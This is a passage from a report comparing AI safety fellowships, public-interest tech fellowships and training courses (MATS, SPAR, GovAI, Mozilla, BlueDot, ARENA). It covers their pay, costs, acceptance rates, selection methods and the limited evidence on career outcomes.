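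The program also includes workshops on how to do research and seminars on the wider field. Halfway through, the engineer submits a research plan, and at the end she presents her results at a symposium. The format suits projects that can produce results within three months. A fellow who hopes for a job afterwards has good reason to choose an experiment she can finish over a harder question that may lead nowhere.

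An extension can relieve some of that pressure. Fellows who have shown promise can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentoring, and about 80% of those who apply get it. The engineer could use the time to repeat her experiment on newer models and write a paper. Her mentors would also see more of her work before an employer asks them whether she can work independently.

### What a place costs

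The winter 2027 MATS programme runs from 19 January to 10 April, or about 2.7 months. MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month and cover compute (the computing power needed to run and train models) up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and $8,000 on non-technical tracks.

| | Technical track | Non-technical track |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $17,280 | $17,280 |
| Compute, at most | $43,200 | $21,600 |
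| Total, at most | $60,480 | $38,880 |

A place for a technical fellow therefore costs up to about $60,000, not counting housing, meals, travel, office space, mentoring and staff. Many places will cost less, because experiments on small models may use only a fraction of the compute budget.

The limit has risen quickly. For ten weeks in autumn 2026, MATS offered monthly support of $5,000 plus up to $8,000 for compute, or about $29,000 in total. Compute accounts for roughly four-fifths of the difference between that total and the new technical limit. An extension adds a stipend of $7,680 a month, or between $46,000 and $92,000 depending on its length. MATS could fund more places by giving each fellow less compute, but it would still have to find mentors for the additional fellows.

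### Part-time projects

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a remote programme for people who can't or don't want to leave a job or degree. Participants apply directly to the projects that interest them, and many have never done research before. They spend five to 20 hours a week on a project for three months, without a stipend. At the end, they present their work at an online event that staff from AI safety organisations attend.

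This design is easier to expand because it needs no housing or offices. SPAR had more than 130 projects in spring 2026, on subjects from AI policy to biosecurity. The design also allows a faster start. SPAR's applications closed in mid-January, applicants had decisions by early February, and research started on 16 February, whereas applicants for MATS's winter 2027 cohort had to apply more than four months before it started.

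A participant in SPAR, which is part-time, works 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks, compared with 480 hours in a 12-week full-time fellowship. Someone who works the minimum will probably learn more about whether she likes research than about how to lead it, but that can still be useful to know before she quits her job.

### Fellowships in AI governance

Governance fellowships often let people choose their own research question. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000 for three months in London. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with a supervisor. The result might be a journal article, a white paper or an opinion piece, depending on whom they want to reach. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has a similar structure and pays $21,000, but is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

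GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers practical projects, proposed by GovAI or its partners, for people who don't want to become researchers. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also has an applied track, where fellows may run policy workshops or help assess grant applications. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows. They spend two weeks together in Washington, then ten weeks with a mentor in Washington, in London or remotely. Senior fellows receive $24,000 and the rest $18,000. Those who work in Washington or London receive another $3,000.

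IAPS selects fellows before matching them with mentors, although the mentors still have the final say. At MATS, the mentors' rankings decide who gets in. MATS's method makes fellows less likely to arrive and find that nobody wants to supervise them, but a capable applicant can be rejected for choosing the wrong mentors. IAPS can accept that applicant first and then look for a suitable mentor.

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows, ranging from an undergraduate to a former senior official in the US Army. At least three had already done research at MATS or GovAI, so some people use a governance fellowship as a second step or a way to change direction.

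Two British programmes combine governance with technical research. ERA pays fellows £10,000 for ten weeks in Cambridge and offers the best of them funded positions of six months or more. Pivotal takes about 25 people for nine weeks in London and offers strong projects up to six months of further support. In a recent cohort, about 90% of those who sought an extension got one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes ERA, Pivotal, MATS, GovAI and IAPS as mainly research programmes, unlike Talos, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe.

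### Fellowships at AI companies

AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on projects that Anthropic researchers pitch, with about $15,000 a month each for compute. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or prior machine learning experience, and has accepted people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Under the terms for its May and July 2026 cohorts, each fellow also received a stipend of $3,850 a week. Stipend and compute together total roughly $125,000 per fellow, about twice the maximum at MATS.

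The company gets research on questions it considers important, and it can watch someone work for four months before deciding whether to hire her. The fellow has close contact with researchers who build frontier models, though she mainly uses open models and public services for her experiments. She also has less freedom than a GovAI fellow to study questions the company would rather avoid.

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, compute and mentoring, and should finish with a substantial piece of work such as a paper or dataset. They can work remotely or at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. They have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

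The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the program hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing doesn't make the fellowship a bad one, but the program can't replace an in-house team. Fellows without internal access can't inspect a model before release, and those who leave in February can't follow up on problems that emerge later.

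Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* advertises five months in Berkeley at $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. Pay varies widely across these fellowships. Harvard career services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* lists Pivotal's stipend for early 2026 as £6,000 to £8,000, which is less than £900 a week.

| Fellowship | Length | Approximate pay per week |
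|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,480, plus housing and meals |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | None |
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks | £1,000 |
| GovAI, Washington | 12 weeks | $1,750 |
| IAPS | 12 weeks | $1,500 or $2,000 |
| ERA | 10 weeks | £1,000 |
| Pivotal, early 2026 | 9 weeks | £670 to £890 |
| Astra | 5 months | $1,940 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 4 months | $3,850 or £2,310 |

An experienced engineer with a mortgage might be able to live on Anthropic's stipend but not on Pivotal's, so low pay can narrow the range of people who apply.

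### How many good candidates do fellowships miss?

Pivotal usually accepts about 3% of applicants and puts the range for similar programmes at 1% to 5%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found acceptance rates below 3% at many research fellowships. At MATS, 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026 received an offer. The rate was 6.4% among those who chose the empirical track and 3.8% among those who chose policy and strategy. These groups overlap because applicants could choose several tracks.

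*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that fellowships may lose many of their most promising candidates for "quite random reasons". Even the best hiring tests predict performance only moderately well, and reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, one MATS fellow describes an experience that fits this argument. Several fellowships had rejected this fellow before MATS said yes, and the resulting project earned the first spotlight talk at the MATS symposium.

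MATS checked how well applications predicted success by comparing them with the ratings mentors later gave fellows in three earlier cohorts. The applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and their application scores explain 25% of the variation in how well they would perform (a correlation of 0.5). If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, selecting by score would admit about 12 of the 50 applicants who would perform best and reject the other 38. A lottery would admit two or three of those 50. The average person admitted by score would perform better than about 85% of applicants.

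The real loss may be smaller, because MATS can compare predictions with results only for people it admitted, who probably differ less from each other than applicants in general do. This makes any application look less predictive than it is. The same problem affects MATS's finding about a coding test, which predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings in three cohorts. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but if nearly everyone admitted can code well, the test could still help turn away people who can't.

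The ratings have weaknesses too. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in their scores. A mentor who likes a fellow's results may also give her higher scores on the other qualities.

Some organisers reply that fellowships have grown along with interest in them. Pivotal, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, but the share rose slightly the following year, so competition there may have levelled off. Even if the acceptance rate stays constant, though, doubling the number of applicants doubles the number of rejections.

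According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Their organisers may have run out of suitable applicants, or they may be too cautious about people who look unusual on paper. The acceptance rate doesn't show which explanation is right, but organisers could test this by offering some of the empty places to applicants just below the cut-off and seeing how they do.

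Some researchers believe that MATS fellows have become weaker as cohorts have grown. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but the mentors also changed, and they may rate fellows relative to others in the same cohort.

### The hours that applicants spend

At an acceptance rate of 3%, about 33 people apply for each place. If each spends ten hours applying, applicants spend about 330 hours per place, and rejected applicants account for all but ten of those hours. The fellowship itself might provide 480 hours of work.

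Ten hours is a reasonable middle estimate for the time it takes to apply to a fellowship. One applicant who tracked their time spent 22 hours on MATS, 17.5 on Astra, nine on SPAR and three and a half on ERA. Applicants can reuse some of this work because fellowships ask similar questions. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* estimates that a careful applicant choosing mentors needs about 20 minutes to read up on each one, or more than three hours for ten.

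Selecting in stages reduces the total time applicants spend applying. Suppose MATS's first form takes two hours, applying to mentors takes 15, and a work test or interview takes three. If all 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 had completed every step, they would have spent about 350 hours for each offer. Most were eliminated earlier, so the figure is closer to 140.

For an individual, applying can make sense even when the odds are poor. Pivotal encourages people to work out the expected value. A student might value a place at £12,000 more than her other plans for the summer. With a 3% chance of getting in, her expected gain is £360, so if her time is worth £20 an hour, she can justify spending up to 18 hours on the application. With a 1% chance, the limit is six hours. Her own odds may be far from the average, though, and she has little way of knowing them. The calculation also leaves out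 the effect on other applicants. Each application slightly lowers their chances, so applicants as a group may waste a great deal of time even if each of them is right to apply.

Organisers can reduce the time applicants spend or pay them for it. Pivotal shortened its main form so that most people need less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants still have two interviews and a work task. GovAI pays people for its work test, which follows a written application and a 20-minute reasoning test. Payment makes it easier for people without savings to take the test, and gives GovAI a reason to keep it short and invite only serious contenders.

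### Better rejections and shared applications

Rejection letters usually give little explanation. SPAR tells applicants that the difference between those accepted and those rejected can be small, and that mentors may turn down brilliant people whose skills aren't the ones they need. Applicants who narrowly miss out and don't know this may conclude that they have no future in the field. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent over two hours applying to a university group's introductory programme, lost interest when it rejected him, and went into ordinary machine learning engineering. This is only an anecdote, and he might have left anyway.

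*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends writing at least two versions of the letter. One tells people who nearly got in that they were close and explains what the selectors value most. The other points people who need more preparation towards introductory material and local events. Its author drew on letters from 26 organisations and planned to use both versions at a new fellowship in Lisbon. Sending two versions takes almost no extra work, but somebody has to decide which applicants were close. To identify them, MATS could start with its waiting list and the other people its mentors tested or interviewed.

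A more ambitious idea is for fellowships to use each other's assessments, which would save reviewers time if they trusted each other's judgement. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests a common database of promising people who were rejected, or inviting them to skip the first round elsewhere. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes giving rejected candidates a letter of recommendation to take to other programmes, describing their strengths and weaknesses and why they didn't get a place. Astra already accepts references and coding scores that an applicant has sent to MATS. For jobs, a reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggests joint recruitment and lists of candidates whom several employers have approved in advance.

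Sharing has a danger that these proposals mostly don't address. Suppose an excellent candidate has a one in four chance at each of four fellowships. If they judge her independently, she has a 68% chance of getting into at least one. If all four rely on the same score, her chance falls to 25%, because one bad day counts against her everywhere. In practice, fellowships look for similar things, so their decisions aren't fully independent even without sharing. Still, it would be safer to pass on recommendations than low scores. Candidates should also have to agree, both for privacy and because they may want a fresh start.

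Shared judgements could also favour insiders. MATS suggests telling mentors when an applicant has a reference from an AI safety organisation, because references of this kind are the most closely linked to selection. But they are only modestly linked to later ratings, and most of that link disappears after accounting for other information. Highlighting them might help well-connected applicants more than it improves the research.

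Fellowships can make some improvements without cooperating with each other. ERA reads applications as they arrive and makes early offers, which spares some people a long wait but may disadvantage those who hear about the fellowship late. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* recommends that organisers publish the whole timetable in advance and let people practise with the software that monitors timed tests. During one such test, the software cut off the post's author without explanation, and only a separate screen recording saved the application. The post also recommends leaving two weekends between an invitation and its deadline. Several fellowships often set deadlines for the same weekend, which is hardest on people with full-time jobs.

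## How do public-interest fellowships prepare people for sociotechnical work?

Public-interest fellowships pay people to study how technology affects a community, or to build something that helps one. AI safety fellows usually spend a few months working under an experienced researcher. Public-interest fellows are often further into their careers, and many direct their own research for a year or more. A fellow might be a programmer who joins a human rights group, a journalist who investigates AI companies, or a professor who works with a broadcaster.

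Mozilla has funded fellows for over a decade. The Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* reports more than 200 fellows so far and offers up to ten places for 2026. Earlier cohorts were larger, and Mozilla announced 25 fellows for 2018–19. Fellows can work on auditing AI systems, privacy, climate justice or open internet infrastructure, so only some are responsible AI practitioners.

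### Placing a technologist in a civil society organisation

Many civil society organisations, such as charities, campaign groups and trade unions, know people whom technology has harmed but have no data scientist on staff. Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows* describes the first year of a scheme, run with the Ford Foundation, that lent them technologists.

In Mozilla's embedded fellowship track for 2026, a host organisation names a problem, applicants propose projects to address it, and the successful applicant refines the plan with the host in the first weeks. One host, Instituto Fogo Cruzado, monitors police violence in four Brazilian state capitals and wants to cover all 27. It asked for a fellow to build software that collects reports from websites and extracts the details.

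If the software counts one shooting three times because three newspapers covered it, the fellow can write a rule that merges reports from the same street on the same night. But staff who have tracked shootings for years may point out that some streets have two in a night, and that publishing an exact address could endanger a witness. The fellow learns to treat the count as a product of software, newspapers and neighbourhoods together, which is what sociotechnical work means in practice.

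The Mozilla Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship* centres on an exchange between fellows, who bring technical knowledge, and host organisations, which understand how technology affects the people they serve. The second cohort of ten fellows began in 2024, on terms of 18 to 24 months. The foundation paired Aziz Tworo, a data scientist who had founded a research firm in East Africa, with the Coalition for Grassroots Human Rights Defenders. Other fellows came from research or campaigning, including Angela Chukunzira, who had studied platform workers in Nairobi and joined Siasa Place, a Kenyan organisation. Each fellow agreed a work plan with the host and had money for a related project of their own.

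Fellows in the first cohort, which ended in 2022, learned a good deal about how organisations change. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowships in the Global South* quotes Amarela, a Brazilian digital security trainer who worked with a 60-year-old community-organising nonprofit. Seeing how hard it is for an organisation to make safer habits routine made her want to study digital security across Brazil. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowship Learnings*, some hosts used fellows' skills for more basic work, such as improving their digital communications and finding new ways to raise money online. A small charity may badly need this help, but providing it teaches a fellow little about auditing an algorithm.

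### What can go wrong in a placement

Simply Secure's *Host Organizations* (2021), part of an outside evaluation that Mozilla commissioned, found that fellows and hosts often disagreed about the fellow's role. Some hosts treated fellows as ordinary staff and gave them tasks that left little time for their projects. Others assumed that anyone Mozilla had chosen must be an expert, and didn't give fellows the guidance they needed. Pay also caused tension because some stipends were much higher than the host's staff salaries, and some hosts responded by giving the fellow more work. Simply Secure notes that Mozilla had largely dealt with the pay problem by the time of the evaluation.

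Hosts and fellows who agreed on expectations at the start got on better. One host said a fellow from commercial software development had arrived as "just a developer" and became an advocate as well. Hosts also urged Mozilla to place fellows in small organisations, where one technologist makes more difference.

Ownership of a fellow's code was sometimes unclear after the funding ended. Under the 2026 terms, fellows own what they make and release their code under an open licence. This resolves the legal question, but a small charity may still have nobody who can repair the software if a website that the software depends on changes its layout.

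The best-known success came from the first group of Open Web fellows, in 2015. Paola Villarreal, a self-taught systems engineer who had not finished high school, joined the American Civil Liberties Union in Boston. The organisation had data on how the police treated Black and Latino neighbourhoods but no good way to show it in court, so she built a map. The Mozilla Foundation credits her work with helping lawyers overturn the convictions of 22,000 people. Litigation on that scale depends on many people, and her share of the credit is impossible to measure, but the case shows why a legal team might want a programmer. Mozilla also says that Amnesty International set up a technology division after hosting a fellow, though Amnesty might have done so anyway.

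### Funding an independent project

Fellows on Mozilla's independent track, which is for people with "proven track records of independent leadership", decide for themselves what to build or investigate. They get $100,000 to live on and $25,000 for the project, while embedded fellows get $75,000 and $25,000. Independent fellows practice setting an agenda and taking responsibility for the result, but they have no host to warn them early on if the people they hope to help would never use their tool.

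Just Tech (2026), a programme of the Social Science Research Council in New York, funds scholars, artists and activists in the same cohort. Its ten fellows for 2027 will study the data centres that power AI, as well as technology in housing, health care and local government. Harvard's *Tech and Innovation Fellowships* lists the award as up to $60,000 for one year, with no restrictions on how fellows spend it.

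Some programmes concentrate on public communication. *CHT’s Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship*, run by the Center for Humane Technology, is a pilot for three mid-career people, who work remotely for 15 hours a week from September 2026 to March 2027. Each writes one substantial report or essay and up to three opinion pieces, with help from editors and a public relations agency. Fellows also get media training and may appear on a podcast. The selectors look for people who reject a strict division between AI ethics and AI safety, which is unusual because the two communities seldom work together. They also expect fellows to believe that AI harms are predictable results of business models, design choices and incentives. A researcher who is well qualified to investigate that claim but regards it as an open question might therefore be a poor fit.

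Two programmes are aimed largely or entirely at journalists. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*, introduce ten people who will write for the site, which covers technology and democracy. They include reporters, lawyers and a campaigner who has run an Indian digital rights group since 2018. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* describes a ten-month programme that puts more emphasis on training its nine journalists. Fellows learn to audit algorithms, obtain documents and gather evidence from public sources (open-source intelligence). For the first time, each fellow also plans how to get the findings to the people affected and to policymakers. At the end, fellows write up their methods for other reporters.

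A journalist who can test an algorithm can do some of the bank engineer's work without the bank's permission. But she will rarely have the bank's data, so she might have to request records from a public agency, or collect the decisions a few hundred applicants received and work out whether they are typical.

### Paying academics to research and teach

A fellowship can change what academics work on without requiring them to start a new career. In 2025–26, the University of Massachusetts Amherst gave seed funding to seven faculty projects on responsible AI. The fellows met every month to discuss work in progress and planned two or three public events together. One project examined AI-generated lessons for school courses in American history and government. Another added a graduate course on responsible AI for social scientists, which could reach more people than a single paper. The theme was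 broad enough to include a tool that transcribes speech into phonetic symbols.

In Britain, the Bridging Responsible AI Divides programme (BRAID) pairs academics with outside organisations. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* puts the total at 25 fellowships by October 2026, and the programme runs until May 2029. Its first 17 fellows came mainly from the arts, humanities and social sciences. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* puts the cost of that cohort at £2.4 million, an average of about £141,000 each. One fellow worked with the BBC on teaching its staff about responsible AI. Another worked with Microsoft Research to study red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that helps run BRAID, hosted a project on tools for AI governance.

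According to Scottish AI's *AI, Arts and humanities research, and BRAID Fellowships*, BRAID fellowship projects could last up to 18 months, and the call was open to researchers from early career onwards. Many projects responded to a question that a partner had set. The University of Edinburgh's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI* gives examples, including Microsoft Research's question about making AI experiences joyful and Inter IKEA's about how company culture affects the use of AI. Working on such questions shows an academic what a company can use and how quickly it needs an answer. But a company is unlikely to ask a fellow whether it should sell a product at all. Applicants could avoid this by nominating their own partner and topic. According to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*, the scheme added seven places in 2025, funded with BRAID, for academics who support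 policy work in government.

### How cohorts and conferences build a community

Most of these programmes bring fellows together as a cohort, even when their projects have little in common. A technologist in a small charity may be the only person there who can read her code, so other fellows are the people most likely to understand her problems. Simply Secure's *Participant Experience* (2021) found that Mozilla-funded participants most valued having the time and money to work full-time. They also valued travel, conferences and the other fellows, and many said their most important connections came from unplanned conversations. Those who lived near a Mozilla office had closer ties with the organisation, which puts fellows who live far from one at a disadvantage.

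Mozilla Festival is a meeting point for several programmes. Pulitzer Center fellows from two cohorts were due to meet at the October 2026 festival in Barcelona and join workshops with civil society groups. ACM FAccT is a similar meeting point for researchers and has invited lawyers and social scientists since its first meeting. People without a fellowship can meet practitioners through All Tech Is Human's mentoring programme.

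The same people often win fellowships from more than one programme. Two of the ten Tech Policy Press fellows for 2026, Varsha Bansal and Tatiana Dias, had earlier been Pulitzer Center fellows. Both programmes may simply have recognised good reporters, but a first fellowship also makes it easier to win a second, because it brings published work, references and friends who pass on news of other fellowships.

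Keeping a fellowship community together after funding ends takes staff time. Mozilla's evaluators recommended an alumni network, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Reflecting on the Past, Building for the Future* announced that it was designing and funding one. *Reflections on the Mozilla Fellowships and Awards Impact Evaluation*, a summary the same evaluators published under their new name, Superbloom, suggests including host organisations and other partners as well as fellows. Hosts might benefit most, because a charity whose fellow has left could use the network to find someone to maintain the software.

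### Fewer places, longer terms

Public-interest fellowships are much smaller than the main AI safety programmes. Anthropic has taken about as many fellows in less than two years as Mozilla has in more than a decade, and MATS had 120 in one summer.

| Fellowship | Fellows | Length | Approximate pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation, embedded, 2026 | Up to 10 with the independent track | 12 months | $1,440 |
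| Mozilla Foundation, independent, 2026 | Up to 10 with the embedded track | 12 months | $1,920 |
| Mozilla Foundation, Tech + Society, 2024–26 | 10 | 18 to 24 months | $1,150 |
| Just Tech, 2027 | 10 | 12 months | Up to $1,150 |
| Center for Humane Technology, 2026–27 | 3 | 6 months, part-time | $1,140 |
| Pulitzer Center, 2026–27 | 9 | 10 months | Up to $580 |

Weekly pay on Mozilla's embedded track is close to the $1,480 that MATS will pay in winter 2027, although MATS also provides housing and meals. The programs differ mainly in length. The 12 weeks of MATS are enough for a well-chosen experiment on a model, but a fellow who has to win the trust of a trade union, interview its members and build something they will use could spend that long just winning their trust.

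Research budgets differ even more. A Mozilla fellow has $25,000 for a year's project costs, while MATS will cover up to $43,200 of computing for a technical fellow over 12 weeks. Interviews and web scraping are cheap compared with training models, but a Mozilla fellow may not be able to afford all the tests needed to audit a large model thoroughly.

The two groups also look for people at different stages. SPAR accepts many people who have never done research, and Anthropic doesn't require machine learning experience. Mozilla asks for people who have built meaningful projects or done important research, even for its embedded track, the more junior of its two. Public-interest fellowships therefore offer recent graduates fewer ways in. They are better suited to a lawyer or engineer who wants to change direction, or to someone already in the field who needs time for a difficult project.

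### Who can afford to take part?

A software engineer earning $150,000 would lose half her income for a year on Mozilla's embedded stipend, though someone at a small nonprofit might get a pay rise. The Mozilla Foundation paid Tech + Society fellows $60,000 a year wherever they lived, which goes much further in Nairobi than in London. It also offered money for health, childcare and other personal needs, without which a single parent might be unable to accept.

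The Center for Humane Technology's stipend is about $75 an hour, and the short week lets fellows keep another job. But the Center pays it in three instalments, when the fellow finalises the proposal, submits a draft and delivers the final version. A freelance writer without savings could struggle if the draft takes longer than planned. Simply Secure found a related problem in a Mozilla prize competition that paid winners only after they had done the work. People with full-time jobs or no other funding found it hard to enter, and Mozilla later changed the rules.

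Applicants also have a low chance of being accepted. Tech Policy Press received more than 2,200 applications for its ten places, so it accepted fewer than one in 200, while MATS made offers to more than one in 20 applicants for summer 2026. The Mozilla Foundation recruited its 2024 cohort through an open call with information sessions, but Mozilla asked for nominations for 2026. Nominations can reach people who would not have applied on their own, but they favour those who know someone willing to nominate them. Mozilla reduced that advantage by letting people nominate themselves. It then invited eligible nominees to send a letter of intent and a full application, so in practice the nomination was a short first stage.

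### Reaching people outside North America and Europe

Mozilla's early placements were mostly in rich countries. Of the 35 Open Web hosts that the Mozilla Foundation lists, 30 had their headquarters in the United States, Canada or Europe. In the first Tech + Society cohort, nine of the ten hosts were in Brazil, India, Kenya, Lebanon or Mexico. Mozilla had hoped to create a new space where activists and technologists could meet, but it found that such spaces already existed and that its money was more useful in supporting them.

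Tech + Society fellows could work remotely, so they didn't have to leave home, whereas most MATS fellows go to Berkeley. Remote work suits someone with a family in Nairobi, but it was also necessary because the Mozilla Foundation offered no visas or help with relocation. Applications had to be in English, but Mozilla allowed translation software and asked reviewers to judge the ideas instead of the language. Other fellowships could copy this sensible policy at almost no cost.

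After selection, language barriers still made it hard for some hosts in Latin America and Africa to communicate with the rest of the first cohort, and Mozilla concluded that it needed to provide more interpretation. Economic crises in countries such as Lebanon also forced it to change how it paid people. Byrd and Rankin (2021) report in the *Executive Summary* of Mozilla's evaluation that some participants from the Global South found the programmes too centred on the United States.

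Eligibility rules still exclude many people. Mozilla's embedded fellows for 2026 had to live in the United States, Britain, the EU, Mexico, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa. This excluded India, where Mozilla had placed fellows before. The independent track accepts anyone in a country where Mozilla can legally make grants, but it requires a stronger record. The Center for Humane Technology accepts applicants from abroad but asks for ten hours a week that overlap with Eastern Time. If that means office hours in New York, a fellow in Nairobi would work them in the late afternoon and evening.

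### Little published evidence on careers

Public-interest fellowships publish very little about what happens to their fellows. Most announce who won a place and what the fellows plan to do. UKRI, for example, gives the number of BRAID fellowships and some of the partners, but no figures for where fellows went next.

In Mozilla's evaluation, which covers 2016 to mid-2020, Byrd and Rankin conclude that the fellowships helped early- and mid-career people become leaders. Mozilla names several, including Terah Lyons, who went on to run the Partnership on AI, and Amba Kak, who became a director at the AI Now Institute. But Mozilla chose these examples and doesn't say how many other fellows had similar success.

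The evaluation rests on little evidence. Simply Secure's *Evaluation Process* (2021) reports 62 survey responses from people Mozilla had funded, 43 of them fellows, and interviews with 22 participants. Only seven host organisations completed a survey. Participation was voluntary, and people who had enjoyed the programme or stayed in the field may have been more willing to reply. Mozilla also lacked current contact details for some past participants. The evaluators had hoped to compare fellows in host organisations with independent ones but had too few people from each programme, so the data cannot show whether a placement prepares people better than an independent project.

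Some participants described a "cliff" when the funding ended, because the fellowship had interrupted their careers and nobody had helped them plan the next step. Superbloom adds that there was little follow-on funding, and that companies recruit more actively and pay more than nonprofits. Mozilla could learn how common the problem is by having one person survey its 200 or so alumni about the job they held a year after their fellowship ended.

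## What do courses, degrees and certificates add?

Courses, degrees and certificates in AI safety or responsible AI range from a 90-minute online introduction to a doctorate. Some people take them before they have a job in the field, and others after an employer has given them the work. People who take the shorter courses generally say they learned a lot. It is much harder to tell how many got a job or work differently as a result, because the organisations that run these courses seldom compare their students with similar people who didn't enrol.

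### Short online courses

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses that take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people start with a course on where AI is heading and what might make it go well, then choose a more specialised one on a subject such as technical safety or governance. They do the reading and exercises on their own and discuss them in a group with a facilitator.

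In forty hours, or about one working week, a lawyer can learn the main arguments about AI risk and which organisations work on it. That may be enough for her to decide whether to go further, but she can't get much practice at drafting policy or running experiments in that time.

The format is easy to expand. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It gives a total of more than 10,000 by late 2026, so about half of the total have enrolled since the start of 2025. BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators in 2022, but it later hired people to lead five to ten courses each and automated most of the administration.

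BlueDot also advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who reviewed 17 AI safety training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), notes that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the figure. The figure also covers only graduates. If 1,000 people start a course and 600 finish, 25% of graduates is 150 people, or 15% of those who started. BlueDot also offers people grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field, so some graduates may have had much more help than a course.

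The evidence is better for BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, which accepted 342 of 450 applicants. Staff judged from applications and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked everyone up online, surveyed alumni, and counted 123 who were working on it more or less full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted such a career when they applied. The other 20 had shown no interest in one, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

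The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in all. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, but £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be cheap if the person then spent years in the field. But ChatGPT came out between the two counts and made many people more interested in AI, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. BlueDot could also have looked up the 108 applicants it rejected. They were probably weaker candidates, so the comparison would have made the course look better than it was, but it would still have given some idea of how many people enter the field without the course.

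BlueDot also had little idea in 2022 who was attending or doing the reading, so the 123 may include people who barely took part. It now tracks attendance and breaks up groups where too few people turn up.

### Five weeks of technical training

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London for people who can already program and know something about AI safety. For the course that ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, 571 people applied, and ARENA chose among them with a coding test and interviews. Its own account gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but 35 fits better because eight of the people it selected couldn't come and 27 started. Of those 27, 26 finished the course.

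Most days begin with a lecture, and then participants work through programming exercises in pairs. The first week is optional and covers the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build them.

The second week covers mechanistic interpretability, working out how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Given the words "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to", a language model will usually continue with "Ann". Participants learn to find the parts of the model that pick out the right name. They also build a small version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

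In the third week, participants study reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They build agents that learn simple tasks by trial and error, then apply similar methods to a language model, using people's preferences as the reward. The fourth week covers evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Participants decide which danger to test for, use a language model to write the questions, and build AI agents to test on longer tasks. ARENA recently added material on AI control, which aims to limit the damage that an untrustworthy model could do.

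ARENA participants spend the last week on their own project and get career advice from people in the field. One week is enough to show that someone can use the tools but not that they can work independently, so ARENA makes more sense as preparation for a fellowship than as a substitute for one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found seven people who had moved directly between ARENA and MATS.

### How much do participants learn?

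ARENA asked the 26 people who finished the summer course to rate their skills out of ten at the beginning and end. It also asked how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Subject | Average before | Average after | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
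| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

By these estimates, ARENA taught in four weeks what would otherwise have taken 9.6 weeks. The gains are large, and some improvement is to be expected after five weeks of full-time practice. But a beginner who rates herself three out of ten may not know what a ten involves. ARENA tried to account for this by asking participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought their ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make their true gains smaller than the averages suggest.

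Right after a course, people may also overrate what they can do. Average confidence in building one kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6, but participants had just built one with teaching assistants available to help. Asking them to build another alone six months later would be a better test.

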